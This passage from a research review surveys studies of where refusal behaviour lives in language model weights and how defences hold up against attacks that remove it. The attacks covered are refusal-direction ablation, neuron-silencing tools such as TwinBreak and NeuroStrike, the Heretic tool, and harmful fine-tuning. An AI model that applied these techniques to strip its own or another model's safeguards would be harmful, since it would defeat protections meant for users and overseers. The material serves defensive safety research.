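The team then asked whether some other subspace might hold safety. They compared the main directions of different updates using an overlap score. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, with k₁ and k₂ directions each, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

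A score of 1 means one set of directions lies entirely within the other, and 0 means the two sets are at right angles. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.02.

Alignment fine-tuning makes a model safer, and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe. If both act on the same safety subspace, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. All the updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The largest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. These two shared a starting point, which might have made them more alike. But a shared starting point can't explain why, in the models fine-tuned only on safe answers, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update.

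Preference training gave the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, and none of ten individual layers in Qwen2.5 1.5B separated safety from learning. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU accuracy and refusals of harmless prompts stayed almost constant across the projections, so general damage and over-refusal do not explain the changes in harmfulness.

The team also compared activations on mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. In some cases, the harmful sets overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics problems. But this comparison could easily miss a refusal direction. If two sets of 100 directions shared all but the one that controls refusal, their overlap would still be 0.99.

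### Could the search have missed a safety subspace?

A defender of safety subspaces could reply that the directions in which training moved the weights furthest aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that alignment concentrates in a few directions where the loss curves sharply. A small step along such a direction has a large effect, so safety training may have moved the weights only slightly along it, in which case ranking directions by how far the weights moved would place it low.

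Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found experimental evidence that safety has a simple structure. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it for ten passes on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks, and the rate fell to 0.0%. The same procedure reduced the rate from 98.5% to 16.4% in Mistral 7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. Both of these final rates were lower than before the harmful training. When the harmful examples were part of a mathematics dataset, Llama kept its full accuracy of 84.7%.

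Zhang and colleagues explain this by the gradient of the loss on safe answers, which they found has low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of it. They also found that these directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful gradients. The low rank is partly expected, because the gradient of a weight matrix on one example can't have a higher rank than the number of word fragments in that example, and a short refusal has few.

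Opposite directions lie on the same line, so these results suggest a strong overlap between harmful and safety updates. Ponkshe and colleagues also found overlap above chance, but no more than between other pairs of updates. They compared entire training runs on different data, whereas a gradient describes one step from one set of weights. The experimental results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them, since further training can restore refusals and leave mathematical performance almost unchanged even though removing a fixed set of directions cannot separate the two abilities.

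### Copying safety into a model without it

The most direct way to test whether certain weights are sufficient for safety is to transplant them into a model without safety training. Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. In each pair, the models had the same architecture but only one was trained for safety, and they copied selected matrices from that model into the other. They tested only prompts that the safe model refused and the other answered, with at most 30 from each collection. The table shows how many of the 30 each hybrid refused.

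| Weights copied | RealSafe pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP matrices | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

Copying the MLP matrices transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention matrices in every comparison. In a larger test on the RealSafe pair with 100 prompts, the MLP matrices transferred 61 refusals and the attention matrices 8. But the MLP matrices in these architectures hold at least four times as many weights, so the result doesn't show that an average MLP weight matters more. The safe model in the Llama pair apparently descends from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, so the copied weights may also carry the effects of ordinary instruction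 training.

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP matrices into blocks of four layers. They started by copying the block that produced the most refusals, then repeatedly added whichever remaining block helped most. They ran this search once for each of the six combinations of model pair and prompt collection, and the block of layers 8 to 11 came first every time.

This result is less decisive than it sounds. The block never led the next-best one by more than one prompt. On SGXSTest, it tied with four others in the RealSafe pair, and in the Llama pair no block produced any refusals, so the choice depended on a tie-break that counted other safe answers. The three searches within each pair also aren't independent, because they use the same models. Still, the block came first again in the larger test, with 13 refusals out of 100 compared with 11 for the runner-up.

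The larger test also suggests that refusal is fairly spread out within the MLP matrices. All seven blocks together produced 61 refusals, so an even split would be almost nine per block. Individual blocks produced between four and 13. Layers 8 to 11 contributed more than an even share, but well under half of the total.

Adding blocks sometimes made a hybrid refuse fewer prompts. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 of 30 prompts with six blocks and 19 with all seven. On SGXSTest, the Llama hybrid refused eight prompts with six blocks and four with seven. Zong and colleagues conclude that the blocks interact, which is plausible because later layers receive inputs unlike those they received during safety training.

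Chance could explain some of these declines. The models generated text partly at random, and at each step the search kept the best of several candidates, which favours lucky scores. The final step had only one candidate, so its score had no such advantage. In the larger test, refusals fell only from 64 to 61.

Over-refusal also transferred with the weights. In the larger test, the hybrid with all the MLP matrices refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, and the one with attention matrices refused 2. These prompts were ones on which the two original models disagreed, so the rate would be lower on ordinary questions. Even so, copying the MLP matrices did not transfer an ability to refuse only harmful requests.

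### Pruning the parts that seem to matter

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether components that seem important for refusal are necessary for it. They used LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that accepts images. For each harmful input, they wrote a similar harmless one and swapped the activations of one component at a time between the two. A component scored highly if the swap strongly changed the model's preference between words that begin a refusal and words that begin an answer.

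The projector, which converts image features into input for the language model, scored highest, followed by several attention and MLP layers in the middle of the network. The team then used Wanda to prune the 30 highest-scoring components to 50% sparsity and tested the model on 420 harmful inputs. A model judge distinguished genuine refusals from incoherent text.

| Components pruned | Genuine refusals | Incoherent answers | Harmful requests answered |
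|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 highest-scoring | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 random, average of ten trials | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

Pruning the components scored as critical reduced refusals no more than pruning random ones. The scores showed that these components can influence refusal, but not that refusal depends on them more than on others. Elluru and colleagues conclude that safety in such models is neither fully localised nor fully spread through the network.

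A believer in localised safety could object that the pruning removed too little. Wanda keeps the weights that contribute most to each component's output, so the pruned components could still function much as before. The 30 components are also more than a third of the 81 in the test, so a random set of 30 would typically include 11 of them. A few critical neurons could survive pruning in every trial. The model also refused only 39% of harmful requests to begin with, which leaves less room to detect a difference.

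This experiment is therefore compatible with Li, Zhang and colleagues' finding that a few dozen neurons affect refusal. They silenced individual neurons completely, and most of the models they tested refused far more often to begin with.

### Which results really conflict?

A small set of weights can be necessary for refusal and also contribute to other abilities, so stopping refusals by deleting such a set doesn't contradict the failure to find a subspace exclusive to safety. Changes confined to a chosen set of weights form a linear subspace, but it would be exclusive to safety only if deleting those weights left the model's other abilities unchanged. The deletions by Wei and colleagues lowered accuracy, as did those in *SafeSeek*.

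The weights that produce the refusal direction could also be widely spread, since many attention heads and MLPs can write to it. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions control refusal in a given model, but they reject the stronger idea that these directions form a stable, safety-specific subspace that survives further training. GPT-OSS-20B is harder to fit into either account, since removing the directions tested so far rarely produced coherent answers.

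Some experiments measure whether a model recognizes harm, and others measure whether that recognition leads to refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the link between that representation and the model's output, mainly in late MLP layers. This fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that a model can still recognize harm after it stops refusing. It is also compatible with Zong and colleagues' emphasis on layers 8 to 11, because the layers that best transfer refusal into another model are not necessarily the ones that fine-tuning damages.

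Researchers disagree about whether the weights for refusal are separate from those for other abilities. Yu and colleagues describe safety units as structurally distinct from those behind general ability. Li, Su and colleagues, who compared the safety weights identified using ten sets of harmful requests, describe safety and utility as persistently entangled. When they used a method that selects whole neurons, 48% to 62% of the neurons identified with at least one set were identified with all ten. That share fell to between 14% and 19% after they excluded neurons important for ordinary answers, so much of what had looked like a stable core for safety supported general abilities.

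Yu and colleagues' best reply is that importance scores only estimate the effects of deletion, while their masks are trained on its actual effects and may find a cleaner set. The other side's best reply is that deleting even this cleaner set lowered Llama's MMLU score by 5.5 points, and that nobody has shown that the set is the same for different harmful requests. Training the masks separately on each of the ten collections would test whether it is.

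Researchers also disagree about whether safety has a fixed location. Li, Su and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier method for finding "safety layers" in the middle of a network. The first stage, which looks for layers where activations on harmful and ordinary requests diverge, gave consistent results, but the second, which is supposed to identify the exact layers, did not. There is thus better evidence for a tendency toward the middle of the network, as in Zong and colleagues' searches, than for any precise boundary.

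Theoretical accounts of the weights differ too. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes alignment as concentrated where the loss curves sharply, while *When Safety Routing Breaks* finds that alignment makes the safety geometry flatter than in the baseline model. Both could be right if alignment lowers the curvature overall but leaves a few sharp directions.

Failed attempts to protect a small region don't prove that safety is spread out. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that even updates that start at right angles to the sensitive directions get pulled into them as fine-tuning continues. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over when the identified ones are frozen.

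The location of refusal may also depend on how the model is trained. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes a method that disables the dominant refusal neurons during safety training, so the rest of the network has to learn to refuse. If refusal can move this way, the small sets found in current models could reflect their training rather than a limit on where a network can hold safety.

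## Can safety training be made to survive weight surgery?

Extra training can make refusals much harder to remove by pruning or by projecting out a direction, but there is little evidence that it protects against harmful fine-tuning. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) removed the refusal direction from two versions of Llama 3 8B. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary version's answers then scored 0.75, while those from the version with their extra training scored 0.05. But in *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested seven other defences by fine-tuning the defended models on harmful data, and all the models ended up about as harmful as an undefended one.

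Developers apply most of these defences before anyone else changes the model, unlike repair after fine-tuning or safety-aware merging. The usual aim is to make refusal redundant, so that the model still refuses when one part of the network fails.

### Silencing safety neurons during training

Addition by Subtraction starts with TwinBreak, an earlier attack that finds neurons important for refusal. TwinBreak uses pairs of similarly worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless. In each of five rounds, it measures how differently each MLP neuron responds to the two prompts, then silences the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest average difference.

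Dashtbani and Dmitrienko rank these neurons by importance and silence the top fifth. They then give the model preference training that favours safe answers over harmful ones. Every 200 steps they silence another fifth, so by the last stage the model has to refuse without any of the ranked neurons. Finally, they switch all the neurons back on, so the finished model has both its original refusal neurons and whatever took over from them during training. They identify the neurons only once, because they found it unnecessary to search for new safety neurons and repeat the process.

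The table shows results before and after this training. The first three columns of results give harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 after an attack on the weights or activations. For TwinBreak, which ran a new search on the retrained model, the score uses each prompt's highest result across five rounds. NeuroStrike also silences neurons, but it finds them by training classifiers on the activations.

| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreaks answered | Harmless prompts refused |
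|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% | 3% → 1% |

NeuroStrike and the removal of the refusal direction are the most informative tests, because the training used neither. Both became much less effective, although NeuroStrike still got fairly harmful answers from the two models in the bottom rows.

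The team also tested which parts of the procedure matter, using Gemma and TwinBreak. Preference training alone reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and silencing random neurons during training gave 0.50. Silencing all the chosen neurons at the start gave 0.38, while silencing them gradually gave 0.23. So the choice of neurons matters, though ordinary preference training accounts for a good part of the improvement.

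Running TwinBreak for 15 rounds instead of five, enough to disable 15% of the neurons, raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The team measured utility only before the attacks, so broken text may explain some of these low scores. Even the undefended Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.35 in the fifth round, well below its overall score of 0.74, perhaps because heavy pruning had damaged its answers.

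Before any attack, the defended models' MMLU scores ranged from 3.2 points below the originals' to 0.7 points above. Over-refusal stayed low, but on a fairly easy test. The test used 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, and at least the two Llama models had trained on 150 others from the same collection.

### Removing one refusal direction after another

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) applies a similar idea to directions in the activations. In engineering, a lock is fail-closed if it stays shut when a component breaks. Most chat models are fail-open, because removing one direction is enough to make them comply with harmful requests.

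Their method works in rounds. Each round uses the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues to find a direction that controls refusal. It then projects out that direction and all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. If the columns of Q are directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that together span everything found so far, each activation x becomes

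x′ = x − QQᵀx

Suppose activations have three numbers and the first two rounds found the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing both turns the activation (3, 4, 2) into (0, 0, 2), so any refusal must depend on the third number. A second term in the loss keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original's. The team ran ten rounds and kept the version that did best on held-out jailbreaks.

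In Llama 3 8B, projecting out all ten directions at once raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. The same test raised the rate to 97% in a comparison model whose training removed only the latest direction in each round. Removing the earlier directions as well during training evidently gives the model redundant ways to refuse. However, removing a direction found by gradient search raised the rate to 17%, so an attacker who optimises a direction may do better than one who removes the ten from training. The same attack had a 93% success rate on the undefended model.

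Coalson and Hong also tested an attack they hadn't trained against. Following Wei and colleagues, they deleted weights that score highly for safety but not for utility. Three of the four undefended models answered at least 85% of harmful requests after losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks. The attack also worked on the defended models, but they typically lost about 19% of their accuracy before they reached that level. The researchers identified refusals by their opening words, so broken text may have counted as compliance, and these figures may understate how robust the defended models are.

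The method also cut the average success rate of six jailbreaks across five models from 28% to 1.6%. It was less effective when the attacker wrote the first words of the answer. In Llama 3 8B, that attack still worked on 84 to 88% of harmful requests.

The training made most models refuse more harmless requests. On 50 harmless XSTest prompts, the share that models answered fell from 92% to 80% on average, and Llama 2's share fell from 72% to 46%. The paper's headline figure of 88.5% is higher because half of it comes from ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse. Accuracy on general tasks fell by at most about one percentage point.

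### Teaching a model to explain its refusals

Another way to spread refusal out is to change how refusals are written. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), who also added the refusal direction to models' weights, tried this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. Most refusals are short and begin the same way, and they suspected that this is why refusal depends on one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer answers to 4,289 harmful prompts, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three models on these answers and 5,711 ordinary examples, then removed the refusal direction from the models.

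The table also shows the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, before and after the removal.

| Model | Refusals, standard | Refusals, extended | Distance, standard | Distance, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% | 112 → 83 | 75 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% | 101 → 67 | 80 → 72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% | 76 → 47 | 75 → 65 |

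Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the surviving refusals to the smaller drop in distance, which means that the extended models still represent harmful and harmless prompts differently. But distance alone can't explain the result, because after the attack the two kinds of prompt are further apart in the standard Llama 2 model (83) than in the extended one (61), and the standard model refuses far less. The result probably depends on how much of the difference that triggers refusal lies along the direction that the attack removes.

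*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) offers a more detailed explanation, based on a version of OLMo 2 with one billion weights. It traces the refusal direction to the training signal from the first words of refusals. If most refusals begin alike, training pushes the activations in nearly the same direction every time. Stable rank is one measure of how much these changes vary in direction. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 102/100, or about 1, while three equal values give 3. More varied first words raised the stable rank and were associated with refusals that were harder to remove. Extended refusals begin with an overview of the topic, so their first words vary. Even so, variety in refusals is unlikely to be a complete defence, according to the paper.

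The tests of extended refusals are narrow. The team tried many candidate directions and kept the one that removed the most refusals without making too much of the text incoherent, but they tested no other kind of surgery. They also didn't test over-refusal or further fine-tuning. The judge sorted answers only into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted answers that gave the neutral overview without refusing as refusals. Training lowered MMLU by only about one point. The attack lowered it by a further five points in two of the models, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities.

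### Putting safety into pretraining

Safety pretraining starts earlier, by changing the text a model first learns from. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B. One was trained on ordinary data and another only on text that a classifier had labeled safe. The other four added unsafe text rewritten as educational material. Of these four, one added nothing else, one also had tags marking harmful content, one had example refusals, and one had both tags and refusals.

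The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after projecting out a direction. The version with all the ingredients kept nearly all its refusals, and the one with rewritten text and tags also changed little. The version with rewritten text alone initially refused more harmful prompts than any other, but it answered many of them after the removal. Few models refused harmless prompts before or after the removal.

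These results suggest that combining ingredients helps, but they are too limited to rank the combinations precisely. With 50 prompts, chance typically moves a rate near 50% by about seven percentage points, and the paper has no error bars. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six pretraining versions added refusals alone.

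The attack may also have been weaker than usual. As the paper describes it, the team subtracted each group's average from that group's activations, then took the direction in which the results varied most. In the earlier example, where harmless requests averaged (1, 2) and harmful ones (5, 5), this would move both averages to (0, 0) and erase the difference the attack is supposed to find. The procedure still removed many refusals from some models, but it didn't affect Qwen3. The study doesn't cover pruning or further fine-tuning, and it doesn't measure general ability.

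### Pruning that tries to spare refusal

Developers can also try to protect refusal while pruning a model. Adding safety examples to the calibration data helped when Chhabra and Khalili pruned with Wanda, but not when Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers.

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* uses safety examples to prune differently for each batch of prompts. It first records how active each channel, or input to a weight matrix, is on harmful and on harmless prompts. For each new batch, it runs a small sample a few layers ahead and compares the channels' shares of activity with both records. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of shares p is from a reference set q:

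KL = sum over channels of p × log(p/q)

Suppose two channels have shares of 0.5 each in the new batch, 0.6 and 0.4 on harmful prompts, and 0.9 and 0.1 on harmless ones. The batch looks harmful because its divergence is 0.02 from the harmful record and 0.51 from the harmless one. The method then protects the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total, and chooses the rest by ordinary importance. The printed formula swaps the two divergences, but the paper's diagram shows the rule as described here.

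With 30% of the channels in Llama 2 7B chat pruned, accuracy (agreement with the unpruned model on whether to refuse) was 0.741 with protection and 0.575 when the same pruning method was used without it. A table in the same paper gives the unprotected figure as 0.624, which would reduce the gain from about 17 points to 12. In Qwen2.5 14B, the gain was only about four points (0.858 against 0.820).

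The protected channels may include some that help the model understand or answer harmful requests, since a channel can be active on a harmful prompt without causing a refusal. The paper reports no general benchmark, so it is unknown whether or how much the method reduces the model's general ability. The method also leaves the stored weights unchanged and skips different channels each time. It can prevent accidental loss of safety training, but it can't stop someone who has the weights from removing that training deliberately.

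### Defences tested by other teams

Developers usually test a defence mainly against the attack they had in mind. According to Brugere and colleagues, every earlier defence against removal of the refusal direction had been tested against at most one attack of that type. They therefore trained eight models, ranging from one to 14 billion weights, with six published defences and their own, INSEP, and tested them against four ways of removing directions and one jailbreak.

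INSEP makes the refusal direction hard to estimate. It fine-tunes the model to reduce the separability of harmful and harmless prompts along the average-difference direction:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average amounts of the direction in the two groups, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. In the earlier example the averages were 7 and 2, so with variances of 1 the separability is 25/2, or 12.5. If training moves the averages to 5 and 4, it falls to 0.5, and projecting out the direction removes little of what distinguishes the groups. Further terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers, which forces refusal to depend on something else.

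The table shows how harmful Qwen2.5 7B's answers are after two attacks. Heretic is a public tool that automatically searches for the most effective removal. ReFAT and ART train a model to refuse while a direction is missing, and LAT trains it to withstand disturbances to its activations.

| Defence | Standard removal | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 |
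| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 |

ART protects well against the standard attack but much less against Heretic, so success against one way of removing a direction doesn't guarantee success against another. Low harmfulness scores can also be misleading. LAT reduced harmfulness to 0.003 in Llama 3.2 1B, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts. With INSEP, Qwen2.5 7B refused only 6% of harmless prompts, and its MMLU score didn't change. However, INSEP's developers ran this comparison, and their attacks drew on largely the same prompts as INSEP's training. They also didn't test a gradient search on the defended model, although this was the more effective attack on Coalson and Hong's version of Llama 3 8B.

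In other comparisons, too, a defence's protection depends on the attack. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which trains a model to refuse while one precomputed direction is removed. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested it on Llama 3 8B, the model resisted pruning and direction removal but also refused 48% of harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong found that removing an average-difference direction from the same defended model made it answer 16% of harmful requests, while removing a direction found by gradient search made it answer 38%. The attacks TwinBreak and NeuroStrike both silence neurons, but another defence, Circuit Breaker, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.81 to 0.16 under TwinBreak and only from 0.84 to 0.79 under NeuroStrike.

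*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) tries to mislead the attacker. It rewrites a few unimportant MLP neurons to produce false signals at right angles to the refusal direction. Someone who compares activations on harmful and harmless prompts then finds and removes the decoy instead. The method needs no fine-tuning and adds no computation at inference. But the real refusal direction is still there, so an attacker who finds it another way could presumably still remove it.

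### Further fine-tuning

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they try to stop, and Coalson and Hong don't test it. Brugere and colleagues tested it in one small experiment, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on harmful data for 100 steps. The model's harmfulness score was 0.73 without a defence and ranged from 0.71 to 0.79 with the seven defences, four of which did worse than no defence. INSEP scored 0.72, although the most effective direction removal had raised its score only to 0.15. Even Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, scored 0.76.

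Redundancy may help less here because fine-tuning can change every part that sustains refusal at once, whereas pruning and direction removal target parts that the attacker has to find first. The experiment covered only one small model and didn't include Addition by Subtraction, fail-closed alignment or extended refusals, so one of these defences could do better. It also used only harmful data, so a defence that failed might still preserve refusals when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data, which would make it useful to people who want to keep them.
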